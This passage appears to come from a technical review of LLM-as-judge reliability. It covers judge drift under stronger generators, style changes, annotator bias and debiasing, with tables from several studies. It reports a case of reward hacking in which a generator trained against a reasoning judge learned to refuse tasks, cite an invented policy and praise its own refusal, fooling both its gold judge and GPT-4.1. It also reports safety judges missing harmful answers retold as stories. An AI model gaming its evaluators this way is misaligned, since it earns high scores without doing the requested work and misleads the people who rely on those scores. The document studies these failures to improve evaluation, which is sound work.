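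More training on a new task can help when a broadly trained judge does poorly on it. Xu and colleagues tested FARE-20B on judging the quality of test cases for code, a task on which gpt-oss-120B scored only 32%. FARE-20B scored about 12 points higher than gpt-oss-20B, and training it on 15,000 more pairs of code answers added another 10 points.

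## Does a judge stay accurate as models and writing styles change?

A trained judge's weights stay fixed while developers keep releasing new models for it to score. In the main study of this problem, retraining on answers from stronger models improved every judge's accuracy on such answers, usually by a few percentage points. On average, the judges' accuracy fell slightly more on new questions than on answers from new models. In another study, a change of style made some safety judges miss many more harmful answers. The worst failures came when researchers used a judge's scores to train another model, because that model learned to write whatever the judge overrated.

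### Weak and strong generators

The main study is by Singh and colleagues, with the final version published at ICLR 2026. They had nine open-weight models attempt olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, with 20 attempts at each problem. The four weak models got 17% to 26% of their attempts right, and the five strong ones got 42% to 50%.

The study uses strong models as a proxy for future releases, but the proxy is imperfect. Ministral-8B, a weak generator, came out a month after Qwen2.5-7B, a strong one, and some of the strong models are much larger. The study therefore tests the effect of stronger generators more than the effect of newer ones.

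Each item pairs a right answer with a wrong answer from the same model, so the researchers dropped a problem for any model that got all 20 attempts right or all 20 wrong. The weak and strong sets cover the same problems, so a judge can't do worse on one set just because its problems are harder.

The researchers trained judges from three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) using SFT, DPO or both at once. GPT-4o wrote several verdicts with explanations for each pair of answers, and the researchers used the answer key to sort these verdicts into right and wrong. SFT used only the right verdicts, while DPO used both kinds. For each combination of base model and method, the researchers trained one judge on answers from weak generators and another on answers from strong ones, for 18 judges in all. No judge was trained or tested on answers from its own base model.

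The answer key removes annotator error, so a drop in accuracy must come from the answers or the questions. If people had supplied the labels, they might have scored the new answers less carefully or interpreted the rubric differently. But checking which of two maths solutions is right is a different task from deciding whether a missing detail deserves a 0 or a −1, so the study can't show how quickly a judge trained on human rubric scores goes out of date.

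### Four comparisons

Let $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ be the consistent accuracy (where guessing scores 25%) of a judge trained on answers of type $t$ and tested on answers of type $e$. Each type is weak or strong. Singh and colleagues compare these scores in four ways:

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | $\text{Acc}_{strong}(J_{weak}) - \text{Acc}_{weak}(J_{weak})$ | An old judge on new answers and on old ones |
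| Refresh advantage | $\text{Acc}_{strong}(J_{strong}) - \text{Acc}_{strong}(J_{weak})$ | A retrained judge and an old one, both on new answers |
| Backward compatibility | $\text{Acc}_{weak}(J_{strong}) - \text{Acc}_{weak}(J_{weak})$ | A retrained judge and an old one, both on old answers |
| Compatibility shift | $\text{Acc}_{weak}(J_{strong}) - \text{Acc}_{strong}(J_{strong})$ | A retrained judge on old answers and on new ones |

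Take Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO. Its scores on unseen problems were:

| | Tested on weak answers | Tested on strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak answers | 39.41 | 33.94 |
| Trained on strong answers | 39.61 | 40.91 |

The old judge does 5.5 points worse on strong answers than on weak ones (33.94 vs. 39.41). Retraining it on strong answers improves its performance on them by 7.0 points, to 40.91. On weak answers, the retrained judge does 0.2 points better than the old one, though still 1.3 points worse than it does on strong answers.

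The results for all the judges on DeepScaleR, in percentage points, are:

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
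| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on outputs from weak generators did worse on outputs from strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining always helped, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

According to the paper's text, Mistral-24B gained 7.6 points with DPO, but the raw scores show a gain of 4.4 (69.73 − 65.36). Its largest gain was 5.9, with SFT and DPO combined, and the 7.6-point gain was Ministral-8B's. The wrong figure is used as evidence that larger judges benefit more from retraining with DPO, but on these problems Llama-3.1-8B gained the most from DPO.

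### Are the old judges out of date, or are the new answers harder?

The base models did worse on strong models' answers before any judge training, so the drop in the future-proofing figures may not mean that judges go out of date. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.8 to 27.8, Ministral-8B from 33.8 to 29.1, and Mistral-24B from 40.8 to 38.0. Their average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the nine trained judges' 3.6. Strong models' wrong answers are probably harder to spot because the mistakes are subtler, and most of the drop could have nothing to do with the judges' training data.

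Refresh advantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same answers. It averaged 4.1 points, so training on answers from weak generators leaves a judge less accurate on answers from strong generators than it could be. Judges trained this way still beat their own base models by 6 to 28 points on the strong generators' answers.

Retraining on strong answers lowered the judge's performance on weak ones by an average of 1.1 points. Retraining is still worthwhile for a team that mostly scores new models, but scores from the old and new judges are not interchangeable. A team tracking progress over several years would need to run the new judge on the old answers too.

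Effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, business and psychology. The researchers trained only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges on this set. The judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points when they moved from weak to strong answers, and gained 1.3 to 4.4 from retraining. How often a judge needs retraining therefore seems to depend on the subject.

### Updating an old judge

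A team can continue training the old judge on newer answers instead of retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on DeepScaleR, training each judge for three passes over the weak answers and then one pass over the strong ones.

| Base model | Tested on | Old judge | Updated judge | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong answers | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
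| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak answers | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Strong answers | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak answers | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Strong answers | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | Weak answers | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |

The paper concludes that updating a judge gives most of the benefit of retraining it from scratch, but its raw scores contradict this. On strong answers, the updated judges score 3.7 to 4.3 points lower than the retrained ones. The error seems to come from a chart whose bars are labelled as refresh advantage but show how much the updated judge gained over the old one. Bars near zero therefore mean that the update barely helped, not that it matched retraining.

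The comparison is also uneven, since the retrained judges made three passes over the strong answers and the updated ones made only one. More training might have closed the gap. The results also depended on the DPO setting $\beta$, which controls how closely a model stays to its starting point. The table uses $\beta$ = 1. With the looser setting of 0.1, the updated Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B judges did worse on strong answers than before the update (53.1 and 62.4), although Llama-3.1-8B did better (38.4). A team should therefore test an updated judge against the old one before switching.

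### New questions

For new questions, Singh and colleagues compared a judge's accuracy on unseen problems with its accuracy on fresh answers to training problems. For a judge trained and tested on answers of type $t$, the measure is:

$$\text{QuestionGen}_t = \text{Acc}_{t,\,unseen}(J_t) - \text{Acc}_{t,\,seen}(J_t)$$

Of the 18 judges, 17 scored lower on unseen problems than on seen ones, with changes ranging from +0.6 to −10.2 points. Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with SFT and DPO dropped the most, from 81.3 to 71.1.

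This time the untrained models' scores support the researchers' interpretation. They differed by no more than 1.7 points between the two sets of problems, so the unseen problems were not much harder. The most likely explanation is that the judges memorized solutions. A judge that learned in training that a problem's answer is 391 can recognize a correct new solution without following the reasoning.

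SFT judges usually had the smallest drops, but their scores were also lower to begin with. The one judge that improved on unseen problems, Ministral-8B trained on strong answers with SFT, scored 43.9 on them, compared with 60.9 for the same model trained with both methods.

Remembering the questions is useful if the judge will score every new model on the same fixed list. But if users will ask new questions, a test that reuses training questions, as Wang and Lee's random split does, will overstate the judge's accuracy.

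### When people write the answers

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a different change of author, from students to language models. They collected 224 handwritten exam answers that high-school students gave to 14 maths problems, and had a range of language models write 224 solutions to the same problems while posing as students. Human experts scored both sets with a rubric. Four prompted judges then scored them using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric.

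| Judge | Exact match, model-written | Exact match, student-written | Off by 2 or more, model-written | Off by 2 or more, student-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four were less accurate on the students' work. The rubric was clear enough for people to apply consistently. When a second person scored 50 of the student answers, the scores matched exactly 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more.

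Rewriting the surface style did not close the gap, so the gap seems to come from more than phrasing. Mao and colleagues argue that students make more varied mistakes than models do. When they used Qwen3-8B to predict the next step in faulty reasoning, it gave lower probabilities to the students' steps than to the models'. A simpler explanation for part of the gap could be that the two sets contain different proportions of half-right solutions, which are harder to score exactly than solutions that deserve full marks or almost none.

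The results show that a judge's accuracy on model-written text does not reliably predict its accuracy on text written by people, even with the same problems and rubric. These judges had no judge-specific training, so the results don't show how accurate a trained judge would be.

### The same answer in a different style

To isolate the effect of style, researchers need two versions of an answer that deserve the same label. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) made such versions in *Know Thy Judge* to test four open safety judges, which decide whether a model's answer is harmful. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. A person then labelled the rewrites without seeing the judges' original labels, and agreed with the original human labels on at least 99% of the rewrites.

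The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each judge missed. The last two columns show how many of the 50 safe answers it wrongly called harmful.

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, list | Missed, news | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
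| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful answers when they were retold as stories. Its overall accuracy fell much less, from 83% to 75%, because it also wrongly flagged fewer safe answers. ShieldGemma and WildGuard, like the HarmBench classifier, were more likely to call any answer safe when it was written as a story. This suggests that a different cut-off for each style could recover some of the lost accuracy.

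The rewriting model can't be the whole explanation, since it also wrote the lists, which had almost no effect. The main weakness is the small sample. WildGuard's increase is five answers, which could be chance, but the HarmBench classifier's increase of twelve is harder to attribute to chance.

A team building a judge can easily repeat this test. It can rewrite answers that already have human scores, ask someone to confirm that the scores still apply, and see whether the judge's scores change. A bulleted version of the library answer, with the same mistake about weekends, should get the same accuracy score as the original. Its conciseness score might reasonably change if the new version is longer, so the team has to check each criterion separately.

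Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) automated such tests for the research organization RAND in *Judge Reliability Harness*. They changed spacing, wording and length, then ran four prompted judges on the altered texts. The judges did worse on student essays scored from 1 to 6 than on yes-or-no safety questions. In two of the three collections where they varied the layout, average scores were lowest for changes such as extra spaces or blank lines. These results are preliminary because each test used about ten samples. The tests also measured how often a judge gave the expected score, not how often its score changed. A judge that gave an essay and its paraphrase the same wrong score would therefore fail, even though the paraphrase had no effect on it.

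Style can also vary with the model that generated the text and with deliberate attempts to evade safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,642 human-verified labels, found that both factors affect safety judges' accuracy.

### When a judge trains the generator

When developers use a judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model they are training becomes more likely to write answers that the judge scores highly, including answers it overrates, so the judge has to score more of the answers it gets wrong. Other new models may also happen to write in ways the judge scores inaccurately, but their training didn't reward them for it.

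Suppose a judge gives one point too many to any answer that ends "This follows the library's official policy." If one ordinary answer in 1,000 ends that way, the flaw adds only 0.001 points to the average score, and a normal test would probably miss it. But when the generator is trained on the judge's scores, an answer with that sentence gets an extra point that its other attempts at the prompt don't, so training makes the sentence more likely. Eventually almost every answer includes it, and the average error is close to a full point. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without doing the task better.

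Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this without human labels. They used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge, whose scores counted as correct. It scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The non-reasoning judges learned by SFT to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning. For a predicted score $\hat{s}$ and a gold score $s$, the reward was:

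$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

An error of one point receives a reward of 0.99, the maximum error of nine points receives 0, and an invalid score receives −1. Unlike SFT on scores, this reward depends on how far off the judge's score is.

The researchers then used each judge to train generators based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They scored each generator's answers with both the judge that trained it and the gold judge. The agreement column gives each judge's Krippendorff's alpha with the gold judge on ordinary answers, before it trained any generator.

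| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | Fell as reward hacking set in |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell as reward hacking set in |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Stayed low, with reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Stayed low, with reward hacking |
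| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict which judges would work as rewards. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than 0.01, but the gold judge rated the generators trained with them very differently. The gold judge also wrote rubrics for each prompt, and the 14B judge that used them had the highest agreement in the table but still led to reward hacking.

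Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed reward hacking, and a penalty that kept the generator closer to its starting point didn't prevent it either. Longer reasoning helped the reasoning judges. An 8B judge that imitated reasoning of about 43 tokens led to more reward hacking than one that used about 200, and the version that used about 980 produced the highest-scoring generators. The smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, only delayed the decline.

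Liu and colleagues found that the Llama generator trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to fool the gold judge as well. They discovered this by reading its outputs, since the scores alone made the reasoning judges look successful. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the generator refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers checked more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The gold judge's prompt already included a warning about manipulative answers, and adding more warnings didn't fix the problem.

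The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama generator scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and the Qwen-based generators did not match its results. A second Llama generator, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar trick to score 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts.

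The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. If so, a generator that learned to fool a small reasoning judge would also fool the larger gold judge, and rising gold scores would be weak evidence of better quality.

The results are discouraging for judges trained on human rubric scores, because annotators rarely write out their reasoning. A team with only scores would have to use something like the study's non-reasoning judges or the ones trained only by reinforcement learning, and all of those led to reward hacking. Judges trained on human scores might have different weaknesses, but the study didn't test this. Whatever labels a judge is trained on, a team that uses it as a reward needs people to read the generator's outputs during training. The researchers discovered that refusals were getting the high scores by reading the outputs.

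## How do annotators' biases reach the judge?

When annotators share a preference that has nothing to do with quality, their average score includes it, and a judge trained on that score learns it. Adding more annotators doesn't help, and a test set labelled by the same people hides the problem. It is harder to show that a particular judge got its bias from its annotators, because language models often have the same bias before anyone trains them to judge.

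### Averaging removes noise but not shared bias

A score can be split into three parts:

$$s_{ia} = q_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ia}$$

Here $s_{ia}$ is the score annotator $a$ gives to answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the quality the rubric is meant to measure. The bias $b_i$ is the same for every annotator, while the noise $\varepsilon_{ia}$ varies from one score to the next, for example because someone misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong number.

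Suppose the noise in each annotator's scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, and every annotator gives long answers an extra $b = 0.5$ points. Averaging the scores of $n$ annotators divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$ but does not reduce the bias $b$. The last column combines the two as $\sqrt{b^2 + 1/n}$.

| Annotators per answer | Noise in the average | Shared bonus for length | Typical error on a long answer |
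|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With more than four annotators, the bias they share contributes more to the error than the noise does. Going from five annotators to 100 costs twenty times as much and removes less than a quarter of the error.

A judge trained on these scores can predict the bonus, because long answers always get it, but not the noise, which has no pattern. The judge that best fits the training data therefore predicts $q_i + b_i$.

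Testing the judge on labels from the same annotators makes the problem worse. With five annotators per test answer, a judge that has learned the bonus has an average squared error of 0.20 on long answers, all from label noise. A judge that predicted the true quality would have an error of 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. A team choosing between the two would therefore discard the better judge.

Agreement statistics don't reveal the bias either. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, two annotators' scores correlate at 0.50. If half the answers are long, and length is unrelated to quality, the bonus that both annotators mistakenly give long answers raises the correlation to about 0.52.

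### Testing on new annotators

Some biases are specific to one annotator. An annotator who is strict about missing details will be strict on every answer, and if she scores a large part of the dataset, the judge can learn her strictness along with the rubric. A team can check for this by comparing the judge's scores with those of annotators whose scores weren't in the training data.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran this kind of test on three datasets of questions and sentence pairs. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to choose the right answer or label. The annotators had written the examples rather than scored them, and a few people had written most of each dataset. One annotator wrote 24% of the 5,457 science questions in OpenBookQA.

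They first told the model who had written each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger set of sentence pairs. It also rose on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that gain could easily be due to chance. A second model learned to recognize the most productive writers from their text alone, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA.

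The researchers then put all the examples written by certain annotators in the test set and trained on everyone else's. They compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of held-out annotators, by 12 to 23 points. On the other two datasets, it fell for about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI. These numbers are rough, since each OpenBookQA group had written only 1% to 2% of the questions.

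The researchers tested whether new annotators had simply written harder questions by moving 10% to 30% of a productive annotator's examples from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, though seeing a few examples shouldn't help much if the questions were just hard. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples by 380 people. Some of the gain may come from learning an annotator's favourite topics, but either way, a random split overstates how well the model would do on someone else's questions.

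The effect is probably smaller for judges, because people who only score answers don't write any of the text the judge reads. The judge can learn to match its scores to a particular annotator's only if different annotators scored different kinds of text. This happened in HelpSteer3-Preference, where the company that scored the multilingual samples gave scores closer to 0 than the company that scored the rest. A judge trained on both companies' scores can learn to give scores closer to 0 whenever the text isn't in English, whether or not the answers are closer in quality.

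Testing the judge on labels from new annotators can reveal biases that differ between people, but not biases they share. If the new annotators also like long answers, the judge's tendency to score long answers higher will match their labels too. To find a shared bias, researchers need to compare the judge's scores with more careful labels, or deliberately change the text and check how the scores change.

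### Confident wording hides mistakes

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowdworkers to assess summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards, and another marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

In the first experiment, which covered 900 texts, almost every error that appeared regularly lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and errors in restating the request lowered it much less. A judge trained on those overall scores would therefore learn to penalize a refusal more than a false statement.

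Asking annotators about each error separately only partly prevents their overall impression of an answer from affecting their ratings. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have decided that the answers were bad and then found more faults in them. This makes it more likely that HelpSteer2's nearly identical helpfulness and correctness scores also came from one overall impression.

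In the second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language, which produced 1,500 texts. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the text was assertive and fewer when it was cautious.

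The problem is clearest with the cautious texts. Crowdworkers thought these texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' own checks found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues' checks are an imperfect standard because the people who made them had also proposed the hypothesis. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the crowdworkers' own estimate moved in the wrong direction when the tone changed. The crowdworkers also had no training in the task, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained annotators, or several annotators with careful aggregation, might do better. Training could help, but averaging annotators' ratings would not remove a trust in confident writing that they all share.

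A judge trained on such labels would give "The reading room is open every day from nine to five" a better accuracy score than "I think it's usually open from nine to five, but I'm not certain about weekends," even though only the first is wrong.

Hosking and colleagues also looked for the effect in models trained on human preferences. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this finding preliminary. The models differ in many other ways, and assertiveness and rated quality are so closely correlated (0.68) that it is hard to tell which causes which.

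### Did the judge learn the bias from the labels?

A judge that favours long answers may have learned this from its annotators, or it may have started with the preference. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compares this bias in people and in models that had never trained on those people's scores. Rwandan clinicians and five prompted judges scored about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. The judges' prompt included an instruction not to let length affect their scores.

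The researchers report each rater's preference for longer answers as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a higher score multiply when an answer is one standard deviation longer. The last column shows what a 50% chance of a higher score becomes with that added length.

| Rater | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
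| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% |

Longer answers may be better, so these figures may not reflect bias alone. But Gemini and the clinicians scored the same answers, so differences in the answers can't explain why Gemini's preference for length is so much stronger. If a judge trained from a model like Gemini on these clinicians' scores still favoured length, the clinicians would not be the main cause, because their labels should weaken that preference.

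To find out where a judge's length bias comes from, a team can measure the preference for length in the base model, the human labels and the trained judge, using the same answers. If the odds ratio is 3.4 for the base model and 1.2 for the annotators, a trained judge at 1.3 has picked up the annotators' weaker preference, while one at 3.2 has mostly kept the base model's.

Comparing finished judges with one another is less informative, as the new benchmark JudgeBiasBench shows. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built it for *Toward robust LLM-based judges* from pairs of answers in HelpSteer3-Preference, with people's preferences as the labels. For most of its 12 biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote each pair to add a misleading trait, such as extra length, fake citations or a confident tone, to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. A stronger Gemini model then removed pairs whose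 better answer no longer seemed better.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the change}}$$

These are the results for eight of the judges. The final column is worked out from the paper's counts of changed verdicts.

| Judge | Judge training | BSR | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
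|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 10.2% | 83.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 22.2% | 75.8% | 65.5% |
| Selene 1 Mini (8B) | Yes | 23.9% | 75.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Yes | 31.6% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 35.2% | 69.1% | 47.6% |
| Auto-J-13B | Yes | 38.5% | 65.6% | 44.5% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | Yes | 42.4% | 66.1% | 46.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that prompted general-purpose models resist bias better and that fine-tuning may lead judges to rely on superficial traits. The table only partly supports this, because the most robust prompted models are far larger than the trained judges and the comparison omits the trained judges' base models. Selene's BSR is close to that of the two small Qwen models.

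BSR also counts random changes as bias. A judge that chooses at random has a BSR of 50%, even though no trait influences it. JudgeLM was right on only 53.4% of the original pairs, so much of its 31.6% BSR may come from guessing. Its accuracy fell by 10.7 points, almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B's. Auto-J and Prometheus 2 fell by about 20 points, which is stronger evidence of bias, but GPT-3.5 fell just as far without any judge training.

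Comparing two judges that differ only in their training labels would give stronger evidence that judges inherit annotators' biases. The two AlpacaFarm reward models that Zeng and colleagues tested come closest to such a pair. Polished wrong answers fooled the model trained on human labels less often than the one trained on LLM labels, so the source of the labels probably matters, but both models still scored below chance.

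A team could settle the question for its own judge by adding a known bias to its human scores. It would add half a point to the score of every answer that contains some harmless phrase, then train one judge on the altered scores and another on the originals. If the first judge gives answers with the phrase an extra half point and the second doesn't, the labels caused the difference.

The test texts need the same care, because a model that rewrites an answer to add one trait may also leave traces of its own style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a second rewrite that helps with this. One prompt makes an answer vague, so that it touches on many topics without detail, and the next makes the vague version precise again at about the same length. A judge can then compare two versions that have both been through the rewriting model and are similar in length.

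### Identity and dialect

JudgeBiasBench also tests whether a judge changes its verdict when the better answer begins with a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black". The statements about race reversed between 13% and 40% of correct verdicts among the 11 judges that write out their verdicts, and between 18% and 55% among seven reward models.

These figures probably overstate prejudice. An AI assistant that states its race before answering a question about decimals has written something odd and untrue, so even an unbiased judge could give it a lower score. Separating the two causes would require comparing statements about different groups. If "I am white" lowers the score as much as "I am black", the penalty is for the interruption rather than the identity.

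Dialect is a different problem, because a judge can ignore stated identities and still give lower scores to text in African American English. Annotators who don't speak a dialect may mistake its grammar for errors and, if the rubric has a fluency criterion, lower the score. If most annotators make the same mistake, it becomes part of $b_i$ and their agreement will be high. Testing for this requires pairs of texts that say the same thing in two dialects, and speakers of both should confirm that the meanings match. These speakers should also help label the training data, since a judge can't learn from its labels that a sentence is correct if everyone who scored it thought it was wrong.

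### Training the bias out

Developers can add training examples that contradict the bias. Zhou and colleagues took pairs from a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers, each with an attractive trait such as confidence or added detail. They trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B to explain its verdicts, using a small set of GPT-4o's explanations followed by reinforcement learning. They also trained reward models with a loss that compares the better answer with all the wrong ones at once:

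$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of the better answer, $s^-$ that of the original worse answer, and $\tilde{s}_i$ that of each extra wrong answer. $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to score differences. The loss is small only when the better answer scores higher than every other answer, including the attractive ones.

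| Judge | Training | BSR | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after the change | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| | With extra wrong answers | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| | With extra wrong answers | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

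The first two rows show that ordinary training (without the extra wrong answers) lowered the BSR from 26.9% to 20.7%. This is another reason not to assume that judge training adds bias.

Adding the extra wrong answers lowered the BSR much further, but it also lowered the score by about four points on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer. The added answers had a larger effect than the new loss. In a separate comparison with Qwen reward models, adding them to an older loss cut the BSR from 33.3% to 14.4%, while the new loss without them cut it only to 30.4%.

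However, both debiased judges became more accurate when the researchers added misleading traits. A judge that ignored the traits should do about equally well with and without them. The judges probably now treat the traits as evidence against an answer. In training, an extra answer with an emphasized trait was always wrong, so a judge could learn that citations or confidence are a bad sign. The half-point bonus in the earlier formula may have become a penalty.

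The benchmark can't settle this because the misleading trait is almost always in the worse answer. A fair test would also add citations or a confident tone to the better answer and check whether accuracy falls. The training data should include such pairs too, so that the trait is equally common in better and worse answers and doesn't help the judge tell them apart.

The extra data also depends on GPT-4o's judgement, because GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers and then checked that each was still worse than the original better answer, discarding 11.9%. To test whether GPT-4o had approved too many of its own answers, Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with a large Qwen model, which agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of the examples. They consider this reassuring, but a checker that approved everything would have agreed on 88.1%, assuming the comparison covered all the examples. Having people check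 a few hundred examples would be more convincing.

### AI annotators have biases too

When a model supplies the labels, its biases replace the annotators' shared bias. Averaging five GPT-4 scores for the same answer removes some noise but leaves those biases in place, because all five scores come from the same model. Averaging scores from several people also partly cancels their individual biases, which differ from person to person.

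In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe a case where training on AI labels made judges worse. They trained two open-weight models with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4, and measured how often each then picked the wrong answer on RewardBench. They also trained on a version of the data in which another model had rewritten the rejected answers to include attractive but irrelevant traits.

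| Error rate on RewardBench | Before DPO | After original UltraFeedback | After altered UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all tests | 14.3% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B, Chat Hard | 35.7% | 44.2% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all tests | 21.5% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chat Hard | 46.0% | 49.5% | 48.4% |

Because each model is compared with itself, the base model can't explain the increase. The rise in errors on Chat Hard, which consists mostly of polished wrong answers, suggests that the preferences led the models to favor polished answers. Mistral's errors on the safety tests rose even more, from 13.6% to 22.9%, so polish isn't the only problem. The altered data mostly undid the damage, leaving both models only about a point better than before training. No comparison used human preferences for the same answers, so the result doesn't show that human labels would have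 been safer.

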